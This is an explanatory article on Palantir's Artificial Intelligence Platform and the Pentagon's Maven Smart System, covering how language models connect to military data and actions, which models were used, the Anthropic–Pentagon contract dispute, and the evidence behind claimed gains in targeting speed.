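# Palantir's AIP for Defense and the language models in the Maven Smart System

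## What AIP and the Maven Smart System are

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells software for combining an organisation's scattered data and working on it in one place. In 2023 it added the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects large language models (LLMs) to that data and lets them propose or carry out actions. LLMs are AI models, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions, write, and can call other software. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a map-based program for intelligence, targeting and command, uses LLMs through AIP. American forces relied on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, and Poland signed up for it that November.

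Outsiders know both products mostly from Palantir's descriptions, from officials who bought or ran the software, and from documents few people have seen, so it matters who made nearly every claim about them.

### Palantir's platforms

Palantir was founded in 2003 and first built software for counterterrorism work in the US intelligence community. It later sold similar tools to companies. Gotham is its product for defence and intelligence agencies. Foundry is its general-purpose product, used by every commercial customer and many government customers. Both combine records from many databases into what Palantir calls the ontology, a shared model of an organisation's objects, the links between them and the actions allowed on them. Another product, Apollo, delivers updates to the software, whether it runs in a commercial cloud or on a customer's own machines.

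AIP sits on top of Gotham and Foundry. Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes AIP as a secure connection to other firms' LLMs, with a kit for building agents and a framework for evaluating them. An agent is an LLM with the instructions, data and tools to carry out a task in several steps. Because the language models come mostly from other companies, a wrong answer in AIP may originate in another company's model or in the data and instructions the customer gave it.

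### Computer vision, language models and the steps of a strike

Maven used an older kind of AI, computer vision, before it used LLMs. Computer vision models find and label objects in images and video. Developers train them on pictures that people have labelled by hand, in Maven's case at least four million images of warships and other military objects. The trained model does one narrow job, such as marking the objects it classifies as vehicles or launchers in a frame of drone footage.

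An LLM learns from general material such as web pages, books and code, and it will attempt almost any task that someone can put into words. This breadth makes it harder to test than a vision model, which an evaluator can score by counting the trucks it missed. Nobody can list in advance all the questions an analyst might ask an LLM.

The fullest public account of how AIP and the Maven Smart System fit together is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 paper by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documentation and partly on the Pentagon's public demonstrations. In those demonstrations, a strike goes roughly as follows. A computer-vision model detects an object in a live satellite or drone feed, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.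 A human analyst checks the label. If the object is to become a target, the software shows which aircraft or other weapons are in the area, and a recommendation algorithm ranks them. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, and orders the strike from the same screen. Sensor feeds then show what the strike did. The demonstrations show the process as the Pentagon chooses to present it, and they leave out disagreements over whether a label was right.

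Much of the appeal is having all of this in one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same sequence used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. By September the figure given was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). These loose figures suggest that no one has measured the improvement precisely.

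LLMs seem to be used mostly in the middle of the sequence, after detection and before the order. Sean Batir was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, until 2025. CSIS cites his interview with the journalist Katrina Manson for the book *Project Maven*. Batir said that LLMs help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, the military term for possible plans put before a commander. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. Unlike a mislabelled truck, an error at this stage would be in the reasoning that connects many detections, so a glance at the image would not reveal it.

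### From Project Maven to AIP

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Project Maven with a memo of 26 April 2017. The aim was to bring AI into military intelligence, beginning with drone video, which the armed forces were collecting faster than analysts could watch it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against the company's part in military AI. CSIS says only that Palantir joined "shortly after" Google's exit, and names it as the project's main industry partner ever since.

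On 19 April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made LLMs famous, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, discussed their military uses before a Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, Sankar (2023) called Project Maven the Pentagon's most successful AI pathfinder and urged the department to experiment "aggressively" with LLMs. The business uses he thought were already proving valuable were modest: help with writing code, quick prototypes of applications, and better search through documents. For the future he proposed wargaming, "creative assistants for operational planning", and faster assessment of strike damage. He thought many military uses would need classified models trained on the Pentagon's own data.

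The written testimony does not mention AIP, but it lists what an army must have before AI is useful. The list includes data structured to reflect physical objects and the relationships between them, which is close to a description of Palantir's ontology. Sankar also advised the Pentagon to buy commercial software rather than build its own, which was in his employer's interest.

Later that month, Palantir released a video demonstrating AIP for Defense, the military version. April 2023 is the date of a public announcement, so it gives little indication of when any soldier had the software. Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2023 gives only the year the company began deploying AIP. According to CSIS, the scenario in the video illustrated capabilities that Palantir was still planning.

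It is even harder to date the arrival of LLMs in Maven. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to classified networks through AIP. These are government computer networks cleared for secret information, and they may run only approved software. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025 and described that version as using LLMs. These two dates give a reasonable range for the change, but both come from announcements, and neither establishes when American analysts began using an LLM in Maven.

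### The project and the system

Project Maven and the Maven Smart System are easy to confuse, which can lead to mistakes about funding and dates. Project Maven is a programme that covers several lines of work, including vision models that recognise targets automatically. The Maven Smart System, or Maven for short, is the software platform that came out of the programme, and it uses those vision models as one of its many feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to its copy by 2024, according to Manson's reporting.

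Ownership is also mixed. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes the platform as government-owned and Palantir-developed, while Palantir's documentation describes it as "powered by the Palantir Platform". These descriptions can both be true because, under the arrangement that Project Maven's first chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, worked out, Palantir kept the rights to its core platform and the government got the rights to what the two had configured on top of it for Maven. The Pentagon could take that configuration elsewhere, but it would need another platform to run it on.

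CSIS took a list of six baseline capabilities from the same unpublished documentation, which presents the list as incomplete:

- managing the battlespace
- managing targets
- planning operations with the help of AI, and carrying them out
- detecting objects by computer vision
- machine-assisted disclosure
- generative AI

Before American officers can pass intelligence to an ally, they must check it against rules on foreign disclosure, a notoriously slow process. Maven's machine-assisted disclosure component tracks the rules, handles the requests and sends out what officials have cleared. It includes a library of policies that an LLM helps to search or interpret, so Maven uses language models for clerical and legal work as well as for the better-known battlefield analysis.

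The Pentagon divided responsibility similarly from 2022 until 2026. The NGA produced the vision models and handled other imagery work, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text-based functions.

### Money, users and official status

The first contract under the Smart System's own name dates from May 2024 and had a ceiling of $480 million, which is the most the government may spend under it. Actual spending can fall well short of a ceiling. In May 2025 Palantir's ceiling for Maven rose above $1 billion. According to CSIS, the Pentagon brought the Smart System's work into that contract only in the autumn, but *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) treats the increase as one for the system itself. Because these accounts do not fully agree, it is safer to read the $1 billion figure as a limit on Palantir's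 Maven work in general than as the price of the Smart System alone.

The same caution applies to the Pentagon's $2.3 billion request to Congress for fiscal 2027. It covers both the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management platform meant to complement Maven. CSIS doesn't say how much is for each.

The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says that the number had doubled every six months for over two years. CSIS extrapolated from those two statements to estimate roughly 80,000 users for 2026. Better figures now come from James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, who said at a conference on 22 September 2026 that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Harper reports that Mazol tied the rise to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began at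 the end of February.

Palantir's growth rate fits these numbers fairly well. Doubling every six months from 20,000 in May 2025 gives about 50,000 by January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 by September. The reported "over 100,000" is consistent with that last estimate but too imprecise to confirm it. Mazol did not say whether the total includes people who opened an account but rarely used it.

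On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memo that the Smart System become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. (The NGA's share of Project Maven had held that status since November 2023, so the two names are easily confused here too.) Feinberg also moved oversight of the system to the CDAO within 30 days, ending the split with the NGA. He justified the step by citing the system's importance to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's long-running effort to link the sensors and commanders of all the services. The new status gives Palantir steadier funding. The system developed through experiments and exercises, but a later administration would now have to make a deliberate decision to cancel it.

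The Marine Corps is an example of how Maven has spread within a service. From August 2025 it gave several dozen units access, but only through the military's network for secret information. A new licence took effect on 1 October 2026 and opened Maven to every Marine command and organisation, including the reserves, on any network that its users may enter. Terrill reports that some 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before a training meeting in August, and that the service had replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Many of those Marines may never have used Maven for targeting. Officials put the volume of text across the whole system at about 6 million pages a day.

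Poland signed its contract with Palantir in Warsaw on 27 November 2026. The price is roughly $300 million over five years, according to The News International's *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (2026). Jones (2026) reported in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool* that the software will be called Saturn there and that talks went back to 2023. Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz said all commands and branches of the armed forces would benefit, from the General Staff to the Territorial Defence Forces.

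The Polish ministry also tried to settle worries about relying on a foreign supplier. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes its promises that the software would run on the military's own closed infrastructure and that Palantir would have no remote access to the system and no access to the data or the encryption keys. The ministry gave these assurances as the buyer, on the day of the signing, and they do not specify who will maintain and update the software, which Palantir normally does through Apollo.

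### What Palantir tells its investors

Palantir has changed how it presents its military business in its annual filings, for which it answers to a regulator. Its *Form 10-K* for 2023 describes Gotham as finding patterns hidden in datasets, from signals intelligence to informants' reports. Two years later, the company wrote that Gotham lets its users "see, understand, and act in the modern battlespace". In the earlier filing, AIP was a way of using LLMs inside Gotham and Foundry, but by the later one it was a product with its own tools for building agents and automating work. Both filings mention special forces and military officials among users of Palantir's software, and neither names Maven in its description of the four platforms.

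Revenue more than doubled over the same period, from $2.2 billion in 2023 to $4.5 billion in 2025, and the number of customers rose from 497 to 954. (It was 711 in the 2024 filing, according to a summary by TradingView.) Government customers brought in 55% of the revenue in 2023 and 54% in 2025, or about $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion. The breakdown has no separate figure for defence, and government revenue is only a rough guide to it because it includes work for civilian agencies.

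Palantir does not report separate revenue for AIP or Maven in this split between government and commercial customers. A separate figure for AIP would mean little anyway, because Palantir bundles it with Gotham, Foundry and Apollo. Maven, however, is a named product with a contract and a customer, and Palantir readily talks about it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Sankar described its use as being at "all-time highs". Outsiders can only put an upper limit on what Palantir earns from Maven, using the Pentagon's contract ceilings.

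## How AIP connects a language model to military data and actions

AIP gives a language model records to read and a limited set of operations to request. On its own, the model has no record of where an infantry company is this morning, and it can't change anything outside the conversation. Palantir publishes detailed manuals on how AIP does this, but they describe the commercial product. The Maven documentation is unpublished, apart from short passages that CSIS quotes. Maven runs on the same platform, so it probably works in much the same way, though Palantir's *AIP overview* says that features may differ between customers.

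### The ontology

Palantir's *Core concepts* defines the ontology using four terms. An object type is a kind of thing or event, and a property is one of its characteristics. Palantir compares an object type to a table in which each object is a row and each property is a column. A link type is a relationship between two object types, and an action type is a set of changes that a user may make at once.

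An invented example has three object types: Vehicle, Sensor Report and Unit. Vehicle V-12 has the properties "tank", a map position, a last-seen time of 06:40 and the status "unconfirmed". Sensor Report R-88, the drone image from 06:40, is linked to V-12. B Company is a friendly unit five kilometres away. The example also has two action types: "Confirm identification", which changes a vehicle's status, and "Assign watch", which links a vehicle to the unit assigned to watch it.

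"Assign watch" could also notify B Company's duty officer, which Palantir calls a side effect. With extra permissions, a side effect can also send a message to other software, so editing a record may trigger a physical action.

### One request, from question to log entry

According to Palantir's *Getting started*, the person building an assistant picks an LLM, writes its instructions, and sets how random its output may be. The builder can then add tools and "retrieval context", material that AIP attaches to every message. This can be objects from the ontology or documents, such as a brigade's reporting rules. For documents, the builder can send either the full text or only the passages that a search ranks as most relevant, according to Palantir's *Retrieval context*.

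Suppose an analyst asks, "What have we seen near B Company since midnight, and is anyone watching it?" AIP passes the question to the LLM together with the instructions, the retrieval context and a description of the available tools. The LLM can answer at once or request a tool. There are six types in Palantir's *Tools*:

- Action: makes an edit to the ontology, such as assigning V-12 to B Company.
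- Object query: searches, filters and counts objects, and follows the links between them.
- Function: runs a piece of code, which may itself contain an LLM.
- Update application variable: changes a value in the application around the chatbot, for instance a filter on the screen.
- Command: starts an operation in another Palantir application.
- Request clarification: pauses the work and puts a question to the user.

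(The page has a seventh, a semantic search of the ontology, which Palantir marks as legacy and advises against.)

The LLM can request these tools in two ways. In prompted tool calling, AIP includes instructions for using the tools in the LLM's prompt. This works with every model and every tool type, but the chatbot can call only one tool at a time, so complicated questions take longer. Native tool calling uses an ability that the developer built into the model. It is faster and allows several calls in parallel, but only some models support it, and it excludes the command and clarification tools. Without the clarification tool, the model has no dedicated way to stop and check what the user meant, but it can still include a question in an ordinary reply.

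In the example, the LLM would request an object query for vehicles near B Company last seen after midnight. The builder has already decided which object types and properties the query can reach, and Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* says the platform's controls give an LLM only the access a task needs. AIP runs the query and returns V-12. The LLM then writes that there is one tank, last seen at 06:40, with nobody watching it, and proposes assigning it to B Company.

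A proposed change has to pass further checks. According to Palantir's *Permissions*, the user who submits an action must be able to view the object and link types it edits, and the data behind them. The user must also meet the builder's submission criteria, which are logical conditions on the person and the data. Palantir's *Submission criteria* gives the example of an airline that lets only flight controllers change the aircraft on a flight, and only to an aircraft still in operation. An army might let only watch officers assign units, and only to vehicles with the status "confirmed". Under that rule, an attempt to assign a unit to V-12, which is unconfirmed, would fail, and the user would see the reason in a message.

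This is a useful safeguard, but it only checks whether the status field is set to "confirmed". If someone had confirmed V-12 by mistake, the action would have gone through.

If a watch officer checks the image, confirms the tank and submits the assignment, Palantir's *Action log* records the time, the user, the objects edited and the version of the action type. The builder can add other properties, such as the last-seen time, so that a reviewer can later reconstruct what information the officer had. The log covers only successful submissions and omits edits made other than through an action. Someone has to switch it on, and it doesn't include actions taken before then. An administrator can require a log for every action that edits a given object type.

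Palantir's *AIP architecture* more broadly promises "logging for every action taken by human users or AI agents", which seems to refer to the platform's monitoring as a whole. How the Pentagon has configured any of this is not public.

### Automatic or confirmed

A builder can set an action to run automatically or only after the user confirms it. According to a reply to *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a question on Palantir's user forum, the agent in the manual setting fills in the details and asks the user to approve them. In the automatic setting, the LLM's request goes ahead without asking for approval, provided that it passes the permission checks.

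Whether AIP keeps a human in the loop depends on how each action is configured. An army could let the software file reports on its own but require a person to confirm before it tasks a drone. Palantir presents this flexibility as a selling point, promising "a smooth journey from augmentation to automation" on its architecture page.

Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that a human remains in the loop but that the system adapts to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that another representative described a strike in which the platform sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. This automation belongs to the platform as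 a whole and need not involve an LLM. Still, it is hard to reconcile with any general assurance that Palantir's design keeps people in charge, because the customer decides how much people do.

### Logic, Threads and Agent Studio

Palantir's *AIP features* describes several tools the company sells for using an LLM with this system. In Threads, the simplest, a user uploads documents or picks an existing chatbot and asks questions. Agent Studio is for building assistants like the one in the example. Palantir has since renamed it Chatbot Studio in the commercial product, and now calls the agents chatbots.

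Logic is for work that needs no conversation. A builder uses it to make a function that has an LLM in one or more steps and that other software can run. Such a function might read each new sensor report and propose a link to a vehicle already on record. The LLM can apply actions, query objects, call other functions and use a calculator. During testing, the builder sees the proposed edits, but they don't take effect. According to another Palantir guide, also titled *Getting started*, they take effect only if someone calls the function from an action or an automation. The automation can apply the edits directly or hold them for a person to review.

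Maven has its own version of each. According to unpublished documentation that CSIS reviewed, Maven Threads handles "ad hoc analyses with user-uploaded documents", Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants, and Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building, testing and releasing LLM-powered functions. The description of Maven Agent Studio matches the commercial manual almost word for word. This match is the best public evidence that the manuals are a fair guide to Maven, although shared marketing copy does not prove that the settings are the same.

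The LLM-powered policy library, which helps officials who share intelligence with allies, is a narrower use. CSIS does not explain whether the LLM's interpretation of a rule affects the decision to release intelligence. A mistake would waste a few minutes if officials only use the library to find the right paragraph, but if the interpretation affects their decision, they could send an ally intelligence it should not have or withhold a warning it needs.

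NATO's version of Maven provides a rare example of agents in use. *Integrated AI* (Thompson, 2026), a commentator's account based on Palantir's blog, describes a user typing "Show me detections of tum22s", a type of Russian aircraft, into an unclassified copy of the system at an industry event in November 2025. It says the agent searched 12,000 satellite detections from the French company Safran.AI and returned two results in seconds. In another integration, an operator could select a group of drone detections and ask an agent to analyse them against documents on how Russian forces organise themselves. Both tasks closely match those in the commercial manuals. The search result shows the agent's speed, but without a hand count of the aircraft nobody can tell whether it missed any.

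### The April 2023 demonstration

Palantir's video of AIP for Defense shows a longer chain of requests in an illustrative scenario. SAN's *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks* dates the video to 25 April 2023.

AI News (2023) describes an operator responsible for eastern Europe who receives an alert that military equipment has gathered in a field 30 km from friendly forces. The operator asks for details, then asks which enemy units are in the region, and AIP builds a likely formation. The operator then requests new imagery at a resolution of one metre or better. A Reaper drone flies out, and its pictures show a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank.

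The operator asks for three courses of action. According to Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars*, the options are an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery, or troops with Javelin anti-tank missiles, and AIP sends them up the chain of command. The commander approves sending the troops. According to *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, AIP then produces a battle plan with a route to the tank, and the commander orders an electronic warfare specialist to jam its communications. The operator can also ask how many Javelins "Team Omega" has and request a summary of the plan.

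The table matches these steps to the tool types in Palantir's current manual. These matches are inferences, because published accounts of the video describe what the operator typed and what appeared on screen, but not which tools AIP used.

| Step in the video | Likely tool type (inferred) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about enemy equipment | None | An automation or a vision model could raise it before anyone asks the LLM anything |
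| Which enemy units are in the region? | Object query, perhaps with a function | Known units are records, but the likely formation is an estimate |
| Task new imagery and the drone | Action | It needs a side effect that reaches another system |
| Generate three courses of action | Function, or the LLM's own text | No stored record contains the answer |
| Send the options to the commander | Action | It changes who has the plan and what they must do next |
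| Count Team Omega's Javelins | Object query | It is a lookup in a stock record |
| Commander's approval | None | A person decides, though an action may record the decision |
| Plan the route | Function | A route-finding program suits this better than an LLM |
| Assign jammers to targets | Action | It links equipment to targets and may send orders |
| Summarise the plan | None | The LLM can condense text it already has |

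Some steps are much easier to check than others. Someone can catch a wrong Javelin count by comparing it with the stock record, but there is no such record for identifying a poor course of action. The LLM's most important job in the video is at this harder-to-check step.

The accounts differ slightly on the human's role. SAN says AIP suggests the drone flight, while Vice and AI News say the operator asks for better pictures. In the second version, the operator does some of the thinking by deciding that the existing evidence is insufficient.

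The models shown were small even for 2023. Vice names three open-source ones: Dolly-v2-12b, FLAN-T5 XL and a fine-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B. *Battlefield Chat* gives their sizes as 12 billion, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models appeared on a configuration page, and Thompson notes that others may have been available, so the list does not establish which model wrote the three plans, or whether it was one of these three.

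### Where the chain can fail

V-12 was last seen in the field at 06:40. If it drove off at 07:00 and no sensor detected the move, its record still places it there. An object query will correctly return the recorded position, and the LLM will repeat it, even though it is out of date. The last-seen time would show that the position might be old, but the query result may not include it, because Palantir lets builders limit which properties a query can access to reduce the text the LLM has to process.

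Retrieval can also miss relevant information. When AIP sends the model only the most relevant passages of a document, it may leave out an important exception because the passage containing it ranked just too low. Palantir's *Ontology-augmented generation* recommends that when a tool fails on questions its documents should answer, developers first check whether the relevant context reached the model. This helps a developer who already knows the answer was wrong, but an officer reading a fluent, incomplete answer may have no reason to check.

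Even with the right records, an LLM can misread them or make something up, for example by counting three reports of one tank as three tanks. Links to sources help users catch such errors, and AI News reported that every response in the 2023 version kept links to the underlying data. The current commercial product is less thorough. According to Palantir's *Citations*, its chatbots cite documents and ontology objects supplied as context, but by default they don't cite what they obtain through tools. The answer about V-12 in the example came from an object query, so it would have no citation unless the builder had asked for one. Users can open a view of the LLM's reasoning steps, but they may not do so if they are short of time or don't doubt the answer.

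An analyst who has approved forty correct forms in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The action log's required fields include the user's identity and the time of the edit, but none records whether the user opened the source image first.

Permission checks may not catch any of these failures. An authorized user can approve a false statement, and the log will accurately record the approval. Palantir's AIP Evals lets builders test an LLM function on prepared cases, compare models and see how much the results vary between runs. These tests can show that a function usually gets such cases right, but an officer can't use them to determine whether a particular answer about V-12 is correct.

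### The nodding operator

In the 2023 video, the human in the loop seemed to "do little more than nod along" with AIP's suggestions, according to Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war*. Vice made much the same criticism, and both complained that Palantir had not explained how it would stop the LLMs from inventing facts.

Palantir based its case for AIP on control. It said AIP would run on classified networks, let users decide what each LLM could see and do, and use guardrails to block unauthorised actions. A secure digital record would let others review the operation afterwards. According to Vice, about half the video covered these controls. Palantir has since argued that trust in LLMs also requires explanations and rigorous evaluation, and its *AIP security and privacy* lists "Acknowledge technology limits" as a principle. When asked about generative AI in conflict, a spokesperson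 pointed to the company's view that suppliers of technology for lethal force must "understand and confront" the ethical concerns, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts*.

These controls address a real danger, that a chatbot might launch a drone without authorisation. Critics, however, worried mostly that an authorised officer would approve a bad plan, and the guardrails do very little to prevent that. Still, a short promotional video is weak evidence of how officers behave, because an operator following a script has no reason to question the software.

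In *Demonstrating the Future of War*, Vanderborght and Nadibaidze (2025) make a better argument against such videos, that they leave out civilians. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the expected harm to civilians. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze argue that this takes human judgement as well as data, and they warn that time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, can weaken that judgement. Palantir's scenario leaves out this hardest part of the commander's decision because the target is a lone tank in a field.

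A trial could measure whether real officers approve plans without scrutiny. Testers would mix flawed plans with sound ones and count how many of the flawed plans the officers sent back. Some flawed plans would contain an out-of-date position, and others would have a village next to the target.

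## The models used in Maven and the evidence on speed and error

Commercial customers of AIP can choose an LLM for each task from a catalogue. Maven's users have had far less choice because the system runs on classified networks. According to CSIS, its language features ran only on Anthropic's Claude into 2026.

### Why classified networks limit the choice

Most people use an LLM over the internet, on servers run by its developer or a cloud company. A classified network isn't openly connected to the internet, so a supplier has to install the model on approved machines inside the network, and the government has to accredit the arrangement. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most* (German, 2026) reports that Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which ran the secure software, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the cloud. Emil Michael,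 the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, later complained that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he couldn't easily turn on other models.

Intelligence agencies also restrict which secrets their own staff can read. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the AI company Unstructured, gave German the example of an Iraq analyst who should not read covert sources' reports on Chinese military technology. If a developer trained an LLM on all of an agency's files, this analyst might get that material out of it with a well-chosen question. Retrieval avoids this problem because the model is not trained on the secret files, and the software around it passes on only the documents that the user is allowed to read.

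### Microsoft, then Anthropic

On 8 August 2024 Palantir and Microsoft announced that AIP would run in Microsoft's secret and top-secret government clouds, with access to GPT-4 and other OpenAI models. In the announcement, reproduced in insideHPC's *Palantir and Microsoft Partner on AI for National Security* (2024), the companies suggested uses from logistics and contracting to "action planning". They didn't mention Maven, and availability depended on government accreditation.

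Palantir's agreement with Anthropic came three months later, yet CSIS calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's models were still waiting for approval.

The Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic through a July 2025 contract. Palantir remained the department's main channel to Claude, Mathews reports in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products* (2026). "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told her. CSIS cites news reports that the Pentagon used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran and through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

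Katrina Manson, who covers the subject for Bloomberg, said in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that she had reported that both Maven and Claude were part of the Iran campaign. She said the LLMs sped up the steps leading to a decision but did not find targets. This agrees with Sean Batir's account of LLMs working between detection and the order to strike.

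### The dispute over permitted uses

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out while renegotiating the 2025 contract. The Pentagon wanted it to allow "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions that the Pentagon had previously accepted, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late February 2026 that the Pentagon had refused these safeguards.

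They also disagree about how the quarrel started. Michael alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether its models had been used in the Maduro operation. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with Palantir and other partners.

Karp had a commercial interest in both parties. He told Mathews that the department had no plans to use these products domestically, and that it should have "wide license" because China, Russia and Iran would build such weapons anyway. He did favour limits on what domestic agencies may do with AI. If Karp was right about the department's plans, the surveillance clause would hardly have restricted it, and the argument was mostly about who sets the limits.

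Neither restriction clearly covers what Claude reportedly did in Maven. A weapon isn't fully autonomous if a person approves each strike, so Anthropic's terms seem to have allowed much of the targeting work in Iran.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which obliges Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from any product they use in Pentagon work. President Trump separately ordered all federal agencies to move off Claude within six months. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October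 to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

By then Claude was apparently gone from the Pentagon's systems. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS on 11 October that it had "already been replaced." *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said the change had no operational impact. Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. The people who build each application choose among them. *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) covers an interview in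 which Sankar said Palantir itself still works with Anthropic.

Sankar's list covers the Pentagon as a whole, so it doesn't show which model now does which job in Maven. "No operational impact" could mean the new models are as good as Claude at these tasks, or that nobody has compared them closely. It could also mean the LLM mattered less than the speed claims suggest.

### How much faster, and because of what

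The best-known measurement comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises, which found that the corps could use Maven to match the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which handled targets that had to be struck quickly. The assessment describes that cell as widely considered the most efficient in American history. The corps needed roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

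This compares an exercise with a war two decades earlier, with no control group. Sensors, communications and computers all improved in between, so Maven can't account for the whole difference. The two head counts may also cover different groups, since the 20 people sat in the cell, whereas "benefitted from" could include supporting staff elsewhere. Claude probably contributed little or nothing, because Palantir announced its agreement with Anthropic only in November 2024. The result is better evidence for the value of putting data, vision models and weapons on one screen than for the value of LLMs.

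A real case from Ukraine dates from about the same stage of the technology. Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that the Americans once identified what they took to be a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. This is one success, reported without a count of the attempts that took longer or found nothing.

The only figure for the LLMs' separate contribution comes from an unnamed NGA official, who told Manson for her book *Project Maven* that they increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times as fast as before. CSIS repeats the numbers without saying how they were measured, which tasks they cover or how often the faster answer was right. The official's agency also made Maven's vision models, so it had a stake in the tenfold figure. The fivefold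 figure is best read as an insider's impression.

CSIS uses another tenfold figure for Maven as a whole. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson told Democracy Now! that this number was "not exclusively down to AI", and the later pace of strikes supports her. The Trump administration claimed 11,000 targets by the war's 32nd day, or about 350 a day, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The forces had Maven throughout, but they struck roughly three times as many targets on the first day as on an average day. A stock of targets prepared before the war probably explains much of the difference, as does the number of aircraft and missiles ready to go.

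Central Command has described the role of AI only in general terms. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, was referring to more than Maven when he told Bloomberg that AI tools help soldiers "make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*.

### Fourteen seconds per strike

Sankar made the boldest claim about speed on CBS, where he said that one person using AI can plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, a job that used to take 50 people two weeks. That leaves an average of 14.4 seconds of the person's time for each strike.

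He had given a different account in March, in a Bloomberg interview that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, and that one person now plans twice as many in two weeks. The table makes the two accounts comparable by assuming a 40-hour week.

| | March version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Old effort per 1,000 targets or strikes | 1,300 to 2,600 person-weeks | 100 person-weeks |
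| New effort per 1,000 targets or strikes | 1 person-week | 0.1 person-weeks |
| New time for each one | 144 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| Implied gain | 1,300 to 2,600 times | 1,000 times |

Between the two accounts, Sankar's figure for the old effort fell by a factor of at least 13, and his figure for the new effort fell tenfold. He may have had different tasks in mind, such as planning a whole campaign in March and a single day's strikes in October. In March he also said that AI was making American soldiers "50 times more productive than the adversary", a much smaller number that compares them with the enemy rather than with the old way of working. That month he asked on television, "How do you do 2,000 strikes in 48 hours?", according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning and high-speed US strike operations*. Sankar is an executive of the company that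 sells the software, and he offered no study to support any of these statements.

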